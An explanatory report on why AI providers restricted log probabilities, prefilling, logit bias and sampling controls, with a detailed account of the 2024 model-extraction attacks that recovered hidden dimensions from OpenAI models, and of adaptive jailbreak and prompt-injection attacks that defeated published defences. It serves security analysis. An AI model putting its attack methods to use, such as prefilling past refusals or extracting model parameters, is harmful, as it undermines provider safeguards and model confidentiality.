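# How AI providers restricted log probabilities, prefilling and sampling controls

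## What log probabilities, prefilling and sampling controls do

Companies mostly sell access to large language models through an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends text to the provider's servers, which send back text written by the model. The request can also include settings that change how the model picks its words, supply the opening of its answer, or ask for the probabilities it assigned to words. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have restricted many of these controls. Nearly all of them act within the short loop that generates the model's text, which is described next.

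### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, the temperature is *T*, and

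$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. At *T* = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. The server draws one token at random using the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the server draws a special end-of-sequence token, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the first token's probability, times the second's given the first, and so on.

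Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Here is what each control does to them (rounding makes some rows miss 1 slightly):

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (temperature 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
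| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Logit bias of +2 on C | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Top-k of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Changing the draw

Temperature, top-p and top-k are the sampling controls. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, which doubles the gaps between them and makes the most likely token even more likely. A temperature of 2 halves the gaps, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Division by zero is undefined, so in practice a temperature of 0 means always choosing the most likely token.

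Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*. In the example, *p* is 0.9. A alone has 0.67, but A and B together have 0.91, so the server drops C. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which raises A's from 0.67 to 0.73.

Top-p comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, who wanted to know why a good model could write such bad prose. When they made GPT-2 search for the most probable continuation, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they drew from the full distribution, it wandered into gibberish. They blamed the tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to derail a text. A fixed *k* cuts the tail clumsily, because some contexts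 have hundreds of reasonable next words and others have one. Top-p widens and narrows with the context. (This is evidence about a 2019 model. It explains why the controls exist, and says rather little about how much a current model needs them.)

The other common reason to change these settings is repeatability. A developer testing a program, or a researcher who wants others to reproduce a result, sets the temperature low to try to get the same answer each time. OpenAI also has a `seed` setting for this purpose, but *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main APIs, lists it as deprecated and describes it as only a "best effort". Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that the returned log probabilities varied around their averages. They vary because other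 customers' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic and because successive requests go to different chips. If two tokens are nearly tied, this variation can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ.

Logit bias works on chosen tokens instead of the whole distribution. The customer lists tokens with a bias for each, from −100 to 100 in OpenAI's version, and the server adds these numbers to the logits before sampling. A bias of +2 lifts C in the example from 0.09 to 0.42, level with A. A bias of 100 makes a token almost certain to be chosen, and −100 almost rules it out. Developers use this to hold a classifier to its permitted labels or to keep an unwanted word out. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) used logit bias for measurement, to score candidate answer words on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

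### Reading the probabilities

A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token. For A, B and C, the values are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each is the token's logit minus a shared constant, here 2.41, so the gaps between log probabilities are the same as the gaps between logits. An API that returns log probabilities therefore reveals the logits up to that constant.

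Few APIs return them for the whole vocabulary. The usual offer is top-k log probabilities, meaning the values for the *k* likeliest tokens at each position; OpenAI's reference page allows up to 20, though support varies by model. The name invites confusion with top-k sampling, which changes what the model can write. Top-k log probabilities change nothing and only report. They also ignore the temperature, as *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) points out for OpenAI's API: set the temperature to 0.5 and the server draws A with probability 0.87, but the reported value is still −0.41. (The same paper also has the values staying identical from one query to the next, which the GPT-4.1 measurements contradict.)

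In everyday use, log probabilities mainly serve as a measure of confidence. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a set of worked examples for developers, the model sorts headlines into Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. It labels a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as Art, with a probability of 97.23%, compared with 1.39% for Sports. A business can accept high-probability labels automatically and send the rest to a person. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* recommends a similar approach, with a threshold such as 90% or a minimum gap between the top two choices. Autocomplete also works this way, suggesting the next word only when its probability is high. Some fact-checking systems also use probabilities to measure confidence, such as the one in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026).

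A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. OpenAI gave a model an article on Ada Lovelace and asked whether it contained enough information to answer certain questions fully. For one question that the article covered only in part, the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%.

Developers also use log probabilities when they have one model grade another's output. The grader's scores tend to bunch up on a few whole numbers, but log probabilities let developers compute an average. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.4 and "4" a probability of 0.6, the score is 3.6. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that this advantage has faded. On OpenAI's GPT-5-era models, asking the grader to state its confidence from 0 to 100, after warning it against overconfidence and having it argue both sides, worked better on subjective tasks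 than using log probabilities. The direct comparison covers only four OpenAI models grading summaries, so the result may not apply to fact-checking or classification. Still, it suggests that some customers who lose log probabilities have a tolerable substitute.

Log probabilities are harder to replace for checking whether a provider has quietly changed a model. Chauvin and colleagues propose requesting one token of output several times, averaging the log probabilities, and comparing the averages with earlier ones. On small open-weight models, the test detected changes as slight as a single step of further training. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only text. The test requires an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers,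 did so.

### Prefilling and other ways to fix the form

A chat model receives the conversation as one long text with markers for whose turn it is. The model's turn normally starts empty, but with prefilling the customer writes its first words and the model continues from there. The generation loop treats those words as if the model had sampled them. In the product above, the customer sets the first few factors to 1, however unlikely those words were, and the model supplies the rest.

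The standard harmless use of prefilling is to produce JSON, a data format whose objects open with a curly brace. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* described prefilling as a "unique ability" of Claude models and illustrated it with a product description for a smart-home gadget. When asked for the name, size, price and colour as JSON, Claude added a friendly introduction and a closing summary, which a program expecting pure data would fail to parse. With an opening brace as the prefill, Claude began with the first field and stopped after the last. Another of Anthropic's examples puts "[Sherlock Holmes]" at the start of Claude's turn to keep it in character during a long role-play.

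Prefilling controls only the start of the answer, so the model can still depart from the intended format later. Structured outputs are stricter. The customer supplies a schema, which describes the fields and their types, and the provider guarantees an answer that fits it. Forced tool use also constrains the answer's form, by requiring the model to call one of the customer's functions instead of replying in prose.

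### When hidden working comes first

A reasoning model first writes out its working and then writes an answer that depends on it. The provider may hide or summarise the working. OpenAI lets customers set how much working the model does through a reasoning-effort setting, which runs from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every value. Anthropic's API returns the working in a thinking block, often with its text withheld.

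This muddles the idea of "the probability of the answer". *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes it as a sum over every possible piece of working *z* that could lead from question *x* to answer *y*:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

Suppose a model can take one of two routes to answer a yes-or-no question, and the customer can't see which. It takes the first route 60% of the time and then answers "yes" with probability 0.99. It takes the second 40% of the time and then answers "yes" with probability 0.05. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.61. But an API that reported the log probability of the visible "yes" would show the equivalent of 0.99 after the first route and 0.05 after the second. The customer might read 0.99 as near-certainty.

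With real models, nobody can add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that leads to an answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) treats the reasoning as something to aggregate over. A customer can do this crudely by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, which requires no log probabilities. *PiCSAR* (2025) instead scores each attempt by adding the log probability of the reasoning to that of the answer given the reasoning. This requires log probabilities for the reasoning, which a provider that hides the reasoning text is unlikely to release. An answer's probability also changes as the model reasons, and *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines a separate distribution over final answers for each point in the reasoning.

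Prefilling has a similar problem when a model reasons before it answers, because it is unclear where the customer's words should go. If they come before the reasoning, the model starts to answer before it has reasoned. If they come after it, the model may have reached one conclusion and must continue a sentence that begins with another. If they go inside it, the customer writes part of the text that the provider hides. Prefilling is still possible, since an operator with full control of a model can place text wherever it likes. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, describes cutting the reasoning short with an end-of-thinking marker and generating the answer from there. Anthropic did not support prefilling together with extended thinking, its name for a mode with visible reasoning steps before the answer. Where a customer can turn the reasoning off, both ideas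 are as clear as they were before.

### What an attacker may want

The same controls interest attackers, who don't all want the same thing.

Some attackers try to jailbreak a model, which means finding an input that gets it to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. One success may be all they need. Prefilling and logit bias can help them by steering the model away from the opening words of a refusal. Log probabilities can show them whether a change to the prompt brought the model closer to complying, even while the written answer is still a refusal.

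Other attackers attempt model extraction, which means recovering a model's parameters or details of its architecture from API responses. Their prompts can be innocent, because they are after the numbers the API returns. Chauvin and colleagues cite two 2024 papers in which Finlayson and colleagues, and separately Carlini and colleagues, used log probabilities to learn a model's hidden dimension (the width of its internal vectors) and its embedding projection layer (the last matrix, which produces the logits).

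A competitor may instead want training data for a rival model. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and ordinary answers are sufficient if there are enough of them. Log probabilities make each answer more informative. In the toy example, a single sample gives only "A", while the log probabilities give the full distribution of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A reasoning model's written-out reasoning is even more useful, because the rival can learn the steps as well as the conclusions.

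A restriction can therefore work well against one of these and do little against another. Removing prefilling does not protect a model's parameters. Withholding log probabilities removes the data those extraction methods use, but a competitor can still collect text. These categories also don't cover every case. Chauvin and colleagues also cite work by Morris and colleagues (2023) that used log probabilities to reconstruct a hidden prompt, which is neither a forbidden answer nor a piece of the model.

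### Withdrawn or never offered

When a provider withdraws a control, the date of the withdrawal can be compared with the date an attack was published. A control that the provider never offered has no such date, and its absence can't be attributed to a particular paper unless the provider gives that explanation.

Google withdrew log probabilities. Hsiao lists them as available on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 20 tokens per position, and as gone from Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. Availability also depended on the product. The theory-of-mind researchers left Gemini out of their 2024 tests because its API did not expose log probabilities. The fact-checking researchers, writing in January 2026, found them missing from the native Gemini API but present on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

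Anthropic appears never to have offered log probabilities publicly. Hsiao states that Claude has never returned them, in a single table row for all Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for customers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, is consistent with this. It lists log probabilities, logit bias and `seed` as "Ignored", so a request that includes them runs as though they weren't there. But the guide covers only current behavior and gives no reason for it, and Hsiao's table covers only public access, so it would miss any private arrangement with early customers.

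Claude models have accepted temperature values between 0 and 1, but Claude 4.7 and later return an error for any value below 1, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also removed prefilling from newer models, after advertising it as a strength of Claude.

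## How to judge why a control was restricted and what that achieved

Why a provider restricted a control and what the restriction achieved need separate evidence. Suppose researchers publish a jailbreak that relies on some API control, and four months later the provider removes that control. The timing alone doesn't show that the paper caused the removal or that the removal stopped the attack. The provider may have acted because of the attack but barely slowed the attackers down, or it may have removed the control to simplify its product and happened to block an attack that nobody at the company had heard of.

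### Why the provider made the change

An attack can prompt a change only if the provider knew about the attack before making the change. The publication date is an unreliable guide to when the provider knew, because security researchers often warn a company privately and give it time to respond before they publish. A change can therefore appear to come before the attack that prompted it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) disclosed the extraction attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* this way, and the paper already reports the changes that OpenAI and Google made in response.

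If a provider restricted a control after a paper used it in an attack, the timing alone is weak evidence that the paper prompted the restriction. Researchers have published so many attacks on language models that almost any API change now probably follows some paper that used the setting in question. A causal claim therefore needs at least one of two further kinds of evidence.

A statement from the provider, or from researchers who dealt with the provider over the attack, is better evidence of why a control was restricted than timing alone. Carlini and colleagues qualify on both grounds because they dealt with providers over their attack and include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An outside commentator who only points to the dates of the attack and the restriction adds no evidence.

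A close fit between a restriction and an attack is also evidence that the attack prompted the restriction. If an attack needs a logit bias above 50, and the provider then caps the bias at 50 and changes nothing else, the cap is hard to explain without the attack. If the provider instead launches a new model that doesn't accept logit bias, temperature, top-p or log probabilities, the attack explains the logit bias restriction, but something else probably explains the other three.

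A provider may have other reasons for restricting a control. A reasoning model may not work well with a control designed for models that answer immediately. The provider may also want to stop rivals from training on its outputs, or want fewer settings to document, test and support.

The law can also be a reason to restrict a control. Anthropic has begun to watermark Claude's text to comply with the EU AI Act (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). Where several words would do equally well, the choice is based on a secret key and the few preceding words instead of an ordinary random draw. Anyone with the key can later check the text for the resulting pattern. The method therefore depends on the same draw that the sampling controls change. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that on some older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable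 if the customer changes the default temperature, top-p or top-k. The warning doesn't apply to Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which reject such changes.

A watermark would thus explain a limit on sampling controls about as well as an attack would, so the fit is weaker evidence for either explanation. Anthropic doesn't connect the watermark to such a limit in either document, and it released both Opus models before announcing the watermark in August 2026, though a company would presumably prepare for a legal deadline well before announcing anything.

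Four grades are enough to record the result:

| Grade | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The provider, or researchers who disclosed the attack to it, say that the change was a response |
| Plausible from timing and fit | The attack came first and the change takes away what it needs, but nobody involved has linked the two and the provider has given no other reason |
| Another reason stated | The provider has explained the change in some other way |
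| No evidence | There is no statement either way, and the timing or the fit is missing |

Each grade applies to one change and one attack. For example, the 2024 changes are confirmed as a response to the extraction attack, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI or Google also meant to prevent jailbreaks.

"Another reason stated" also doesn't prove why a company restricted a control. The company may prefer to talk about quality rather than publicize a weakness, or it may have had two reasons and given only one. A stated reason should still count for more than the restriction's timing or how well it fits an attack, unless something contradicts that reason, because otherwise a critic could attribute any change to any attack.

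When a provider gives no reason for a restriction, its motive is hard to judge. In the *Claude Platform release notes* for October 7, 2026, Anthropic warned developers that sampling controls and prefilling can each cause an error on the new Claude Haiku 5.5, but didn't say why. On the same day, it limited which web addresses one of its agent tools may fetch, and said this was to reduce the risk of data exfiltration, meaning the theft of private data. Since Anthropic sometimes gives a security reason in these notes, its silence about the Haiku settings is evidence against a security motive. That evidence is weak, because earlier models already didn't allow changes to the sampling controls and a company needn't repeat an old explanation at every launch.

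### What the change achieved

When a provider removes a control, its servers typically reject requests that use it. The second common error is to count each rejected request as a blocked attack. An attacker who sees the rejection can drop the setting, look for wording that has the same effect, or send the request to a different model. The better measure is whether the attacker still gets the forbidden answer, the parameters or the training data.

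The most direct evidence of what a restriction achieved is the attack success rate on the same model with and without the control. Comparing an old model that allows prefilling with a new one that doesn't allow it fails to isolate the restriction's effect, because the new model has probably had better safety training as well. Outsiders often can't test a commercial model both ways, because the provider has removed the control for everyone. They can test an open-weight model both ways, because its operator can switch the control on and off, but then they have to assume that the commercial model would behave similarly.

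A restriction's effect also depends on how much harder it makes attacks for people who adapt to it. An attacker who loses a control may still succeed, but only with more queries, money, time or skill. An attack that needs a hundred queries instead of ten is still easy to run, but one that needs a million dollars instead of a thousand may be impractical for most people, even though it still works in principle.

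The effect of a restriction also depends on whether the control is still available elsewhere. The attacker's goal determines which alternatives are useful. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can use any sufficiently capable model that will provide them. Someone extracting a particular model's parameters needs that model, but can use another platform if a cloud company sells access to it with the control intact.

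The first two measurements depend heavily on who the attacker is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. (A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the model reads for a user, such as a calendar entry.) Researchers usually test such defences on a fixed set of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that takes no account of the defence. In such tests, they had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

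Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tailored the attack to each defence. They used four methods. The first uses gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write attack prompts. The third is a search that keeps a pool of promising prompts and has a language model rewrite them repeatedly. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

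Some of their prompt-injection results make exactly the comparison described above, with and without a defence on the same model. PIGuard is a filter that tries to detect injected instructions. The fixed attack is a standard template, while the adaptive one is the search method:

| Model | Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
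| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

PIGuard appears to solve the problem on Gemini when tested with the fixed attack, but it helps only somewhat against the adaptive attack. With PIGuard, the adaptive attack fails in 29% of scenarios, up from none without it, and needs more tries when it succeeds. The fixed attack never works on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a test with that attack would give a perfect score to any defence, including one that does nothing.

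These figures need some care. They come from 80 scenarios at most, so a gap of a few points means little. The medians leave out every scenario that the search failed to crack within 800 queries, which makes the extra cost look smaller than it was. The filter also had a price: the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini system completed fell from 74% to 39%. And a strong automated attack can still understate the danger. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. (That comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run.)

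None of the 12 defences consists of removing an API control, so these percentages can't be applied to prefilling or log probabilities. The method can be, and the attacks give some indication of what could substitute for log probabilities. Nasr and colleagues found log probabilities "not useful" for guiding the search attack. Instead, they had a second model read the target's written output and rate each attempt from 1 to 10, which a text-only attacker could do just as well. In their reinforcement-learning attack, however, they scored attempts against several defences partly or wholly by perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities, so a text-only attacker would need a different measure. The paper is therefore not evidence that withholding probabilities makes no difference.

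Nasr and colleagues also set a stricter standard than some restrictions need to meet. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they won't call a defence robust if any adaptive attack beats it. That is the right test for a claim of robustness, but a provider that removes a control may only want to make attacks require more resources or turn away casual users. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters have some value against unsophisticated attackers. A fair assessment of a restriction should include the changes in both the resources an attack needs and its success rate, and specify which attackers the assessment covers.

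### A worked case: the top-p default in May 2025

On May 22, 2025, the day it launched Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic lowered the default top-p in its API from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models. It said it made the change "to increase answer quality and decrease tool errors", and that customers could undo it by setting top-p to 0.999.

At 0.999, the server discards unlikely tokens that together hold at most 0.1% of the probability, while at 0.99 it can discard ten times as much, up to 1%. In an answer of 500 tokens, tokens from that last 1% could come up about five times. Most readers wouldn't notice five odd words in an essay, but when a model calls a tool, a program has to parse the text, and one stray token can make the call fail. Anthropic's explanation therefore fits the change well, and matches what Holtzman and colleagues found about unlikely tokens in 2019.

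Even if someone had published an attack that depended on unlikely tokens, it would be a very poor explanation for this change. An attacker could get those tokens back by adding one setting to the request, as Anthropic explained in its notes. In the same announcement, Anthropic also let customers set top-p between 0.95 and 1 while extended thinking was on, which a company trying to keep attackers away from the sampling controls would probably not have done. The grade is "another reason stated", and nothing in the record contradicts that reason.

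The effect on attackers is just as easy to judge and needs no experiment, because anyone who restores the old value gets the old behaviour from the same model at no extra cost. The change set a new default for customers who had expressed no preference and was not a security measure.

That verdict covers only this change. When Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, Anthropic said it would not accept temperature and top-p in the same request, but gave no reason. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 go much further. According to Anthropic, they reject non-default settings, including for top-p, so a customer can no longer go back to 0.999. The order of these three changes doesn't show that they were steps in one plan, since that would again be inferring cause from sequence. The 2025 quality argument explains why the default changed, but not why a customer who wants another value shouldn't have it.

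## Model extraction and the 2024 limits on logit bias and log probabilities

Model extraction provides the best evidence that an attack led to a restriction. In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider with ordinary API access could work out a commercial model's hidden dimension and most of what there is to know about its last layer. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reported nearly the same finding that month. By then OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs because Carlini and colleagues had warned them.

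### Why the outputs reveal the model's width

A language model's last step turns a hidden vector into logits. The hidden vector *g* is a list of *h* numbers that the model has computed from the text so far. The embedding projection matrix *W* has one row of *h* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the token's row by *g*, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

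$$z = Wg$$

The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. Its 32,000 logits all come from 4,096 numbers, so they can't all vary independently.

A model with five tokens and *h* = 2 shows the effect. Here are its logits for three prompts:

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1, *g* = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, *g* = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, *g* = (4, −3) |
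|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 7 |
| E | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | −2 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can still find that, in every row, the third logit is three times the first minus twice the second. Any further prompt would also give some combination of the first two columns.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none can be built from the others in this way. Here it is 2. In general, the logits for *n* prompts form the columns of a matrix *Q*, and the hidden vectors form the columns of a matrix *H*. Then *Q* = *WH*, and since *W* has only *h* columns, the rank of *Q* is at most *h*. The rank is exactly *h* if *W* has no redundant columns, there are at least *h* prompts, and the prompts are varied enough. An outsider can add prompts until the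 rank stops rising, and the final rank is the hidden dimension.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore look at the singular values, which measure how far the columns extend in each of several perpendicular directions. For the table above, they are 10.8, 8.5 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a small number, but the values would still drop sharply after the second. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop after the 2,047th singular value.

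APIs return log probabilities instead of logits, so each column is shifted by its own constant. Subtracting the column's average from every entry removes the constant and preserves the pattern.

The same data reveal *W* itself, but only up to an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix. Suppose someone replaced every row (*a*, *b*) of *W* with (*a*, *a* + *b*), and every hidden vector (*x*, *y*) with (*x* − *y*, *y*). Token A's row would become (1, 1), the first prompt's hidden vector would become (1, 1), and A's logit would still be 2. Every other logit would stay the same too. For any invertible *h*-by-*h* matrix *G*,

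$$Wg = (WG)(G^{-1}g)$$

so *W* and *WG* explain the logits equally well, and more queries won't help to choose between them. Carlini and colleagues prove that exact recovery is impossible for real transformers as well, because the earlier layers could just as easily produce the altered hidden vectors. Transformers normalise those vectors, which rules out many choices of *G* and leaves about *h*²/2 unknown numbers instead of *h*². The researchers had no efficient way of exploiting that.

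### How a short list exposed the whole vocabulary

An attacker needs logits for at least *h* tokens per prompt to use any of this, and logits for the whole vocabulary to recover all of *W*. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000.

Customers could get around the top-five limit by using logit bias to lift any token into the top five. The API calculated log probabilities after adding the bias, but customers knew the bias they had chosen and could subtract it. The bias also changed the total that the softmax divides by, but this shifted every log probability in the response equally, so the gaps between tokens, once the bias was subtracted, matched the original gaps. The limit therefore restricted how many values a single response showed, but customers could recover almost all of them over many responses.

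*Language Model Inversion*, a paper by Morris and colleagues on reconstructing hidden prompts, had already described in November 2023 how logit bias could expose the full distribution. The two papers of March 2024 then showed what the recovered logits reveal about the model's parameters.

### What the researchers recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tested the attack on six open-weight models, where they could check the results. They recovered the hidden dimension to within 1 for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because that model uses only 757 independent directions at its default precision. Their reconstructions of *W* were also accurate, once they had chosen the best-fitting *G*. On LLaMA 65B the typical error was 0.00005, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised model.

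OpenAI then gave them permission to attack five production models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted and checked the full matrix only for ada and babbage. They chose not to extract it from the other three models, to protect the weights. Their headline estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo matches the cost for the instruct version, while the chat version would have cost four times as much. They say GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 were also vulnerable to the attack, but report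 no extraction from either.

Finlayson and colleagues had no confirmation from OpenAI, so their figure is less certain. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They nevertheless guessed a hidden dimension of 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the measured number. They inferred from this dimension that the model used around 7 billion parameters for each token.

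The power-of-two argument is weak because babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two. A dimension of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the measurement without any corrupted outputs. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

These attacks recover at most a model's last layer, *W*. In LLaMA 7B, *W* holds about 131 million numbers, or roughly 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach a second layer, because the steps between layers aren't linear and the rank argument no longer applies. They found "no immediate practical consequences" of knowing the last layer. However, the hidden dimension gives a rough indication of a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

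### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues had a working attack in November 2023 and notified the affected companies in December. They write that Google introduced changes after a 90-day disclosure period and that OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The first version of their paper is dated March 11. If the full 90 days passed, Google can't have acted before February 29, so the two companies made their changes within days of each other.

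According to the paper, OpenAI "removed the ability for logit bias to impact the top logprobs". Customers could still use both settings in one request, but the API now returned log probabilities calculated before the bias was applied. For example, a bias of +2 might still raise a token's probability from 0.09 to 0.42, but the API would report −2.41, the log probability of 0.09.

Developers' reports match this. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that since March 3 the bias had affected the generated text but not the returned log probabilities. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about March 4 and noted that the API now offered 20 log probabilities instead of five. If OpenAI made both changes together, it was showing customers more of each distribution while preventing them from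 using logit bias to reveal the rest.

Google's change is less clear. Carlini and colleagues say only that both companies limited customers' ability to send queries that "supply both logprobs and logit bias". They don't say whether Google rejected such requests, ignored one of the settings, or did what OpenAI did. PaLM 2 had accepted both settings, according to a copy of its request format in the documentation of Llumiverse, a software library that connects to several AI providers.

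Google's later Gemini API had no logit bias. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer moving from OpenAI asked for it, and someone who was apparently on Google's staff promised to pass this on as a feature request. Google therefore seems not to have ruled the control out for security reasons, though one forum reply is weak evidence. Gemini may have lacked logit bias for some other reason, and the 2024 disclosure doesn't establish why.

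The early 2024 changes are graded "confirmed" because the researchers who reported the attack say that both companies acted in response to it. This is the researchers' account, not an official statement from either company. OpenAI's change also matches the attack very closely. It kept both logit bias and log probabilities available and removed only the combination that made the attack cheap. A wish for a simpler API or better answers is unlikely to have produced such a specific change.

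The change had a smaller effect on the reconstruction of hidden prompts. The main method in *Language Model Inversion* for recovering the full distribution needs only logit bias and the model's output token, so OpenAI's change did not affect it. A faster variant also needs the top two log probabilities after the bias is applied, which the API no longer returned. OpenAI may have wanted to stop that variant too, but the researchers mention only the extraction attack in their account.

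### How much harder extraction became

OpenAI's change made extraction more expensive but still possible. Logit bias continued to affect which token the model writes, so the text alone still carries information. If a small bias is enough to make one token overtake another, their logits were close, and if it takes a large one, they were far apart. Carlini and colleagues worked out several ways of measuring logits under tighter limits than OpenAI's original ones:

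| What the API offers alongside logit bias | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities, after the bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log probability only, with the bias limited to two values | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No log probabilities, simplest method | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| No log probabilities, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

By this count, the best text-only method takes about 15 times as many queries as the original attack. Carlini and colleagues put the advantage of having both controls at a factor of ten. At those ratios, extracting the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from text alone would have cost $2,000 to $3,000 instead of $200, and extracting its full matrix $20,000 to $30,000 instead of $2,000. The text-only costs are extrapolations, because the researchers never ran that version on OpenAI's production models.

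Finlayson and colleagues estimate a larger multiple: for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, recovering the last layer's output space would cost $410 with log probabilities and $16,384 without them, or 40 times as much. They priced the older text-only method from *Language Model Inversion*, which is less efficient than the best one in the table. They suggest that OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency for protection. Their estimate also seems to use a base-10 logarithm where the method calls for base 2, and correcting that would more than triple the $16,384 figure.

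A $30,000 bill would deter a student or hobbyist, but it is trivial for a rival AI company. OpenAI is protected from such a rival mostly because the attack reveals so little. It recovers one layer, up to an arbitrary matrix, while the model's other layers remain secret. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the hidden dimension wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. A competitor who wants the model's abilities would probably do better to train on its answers.

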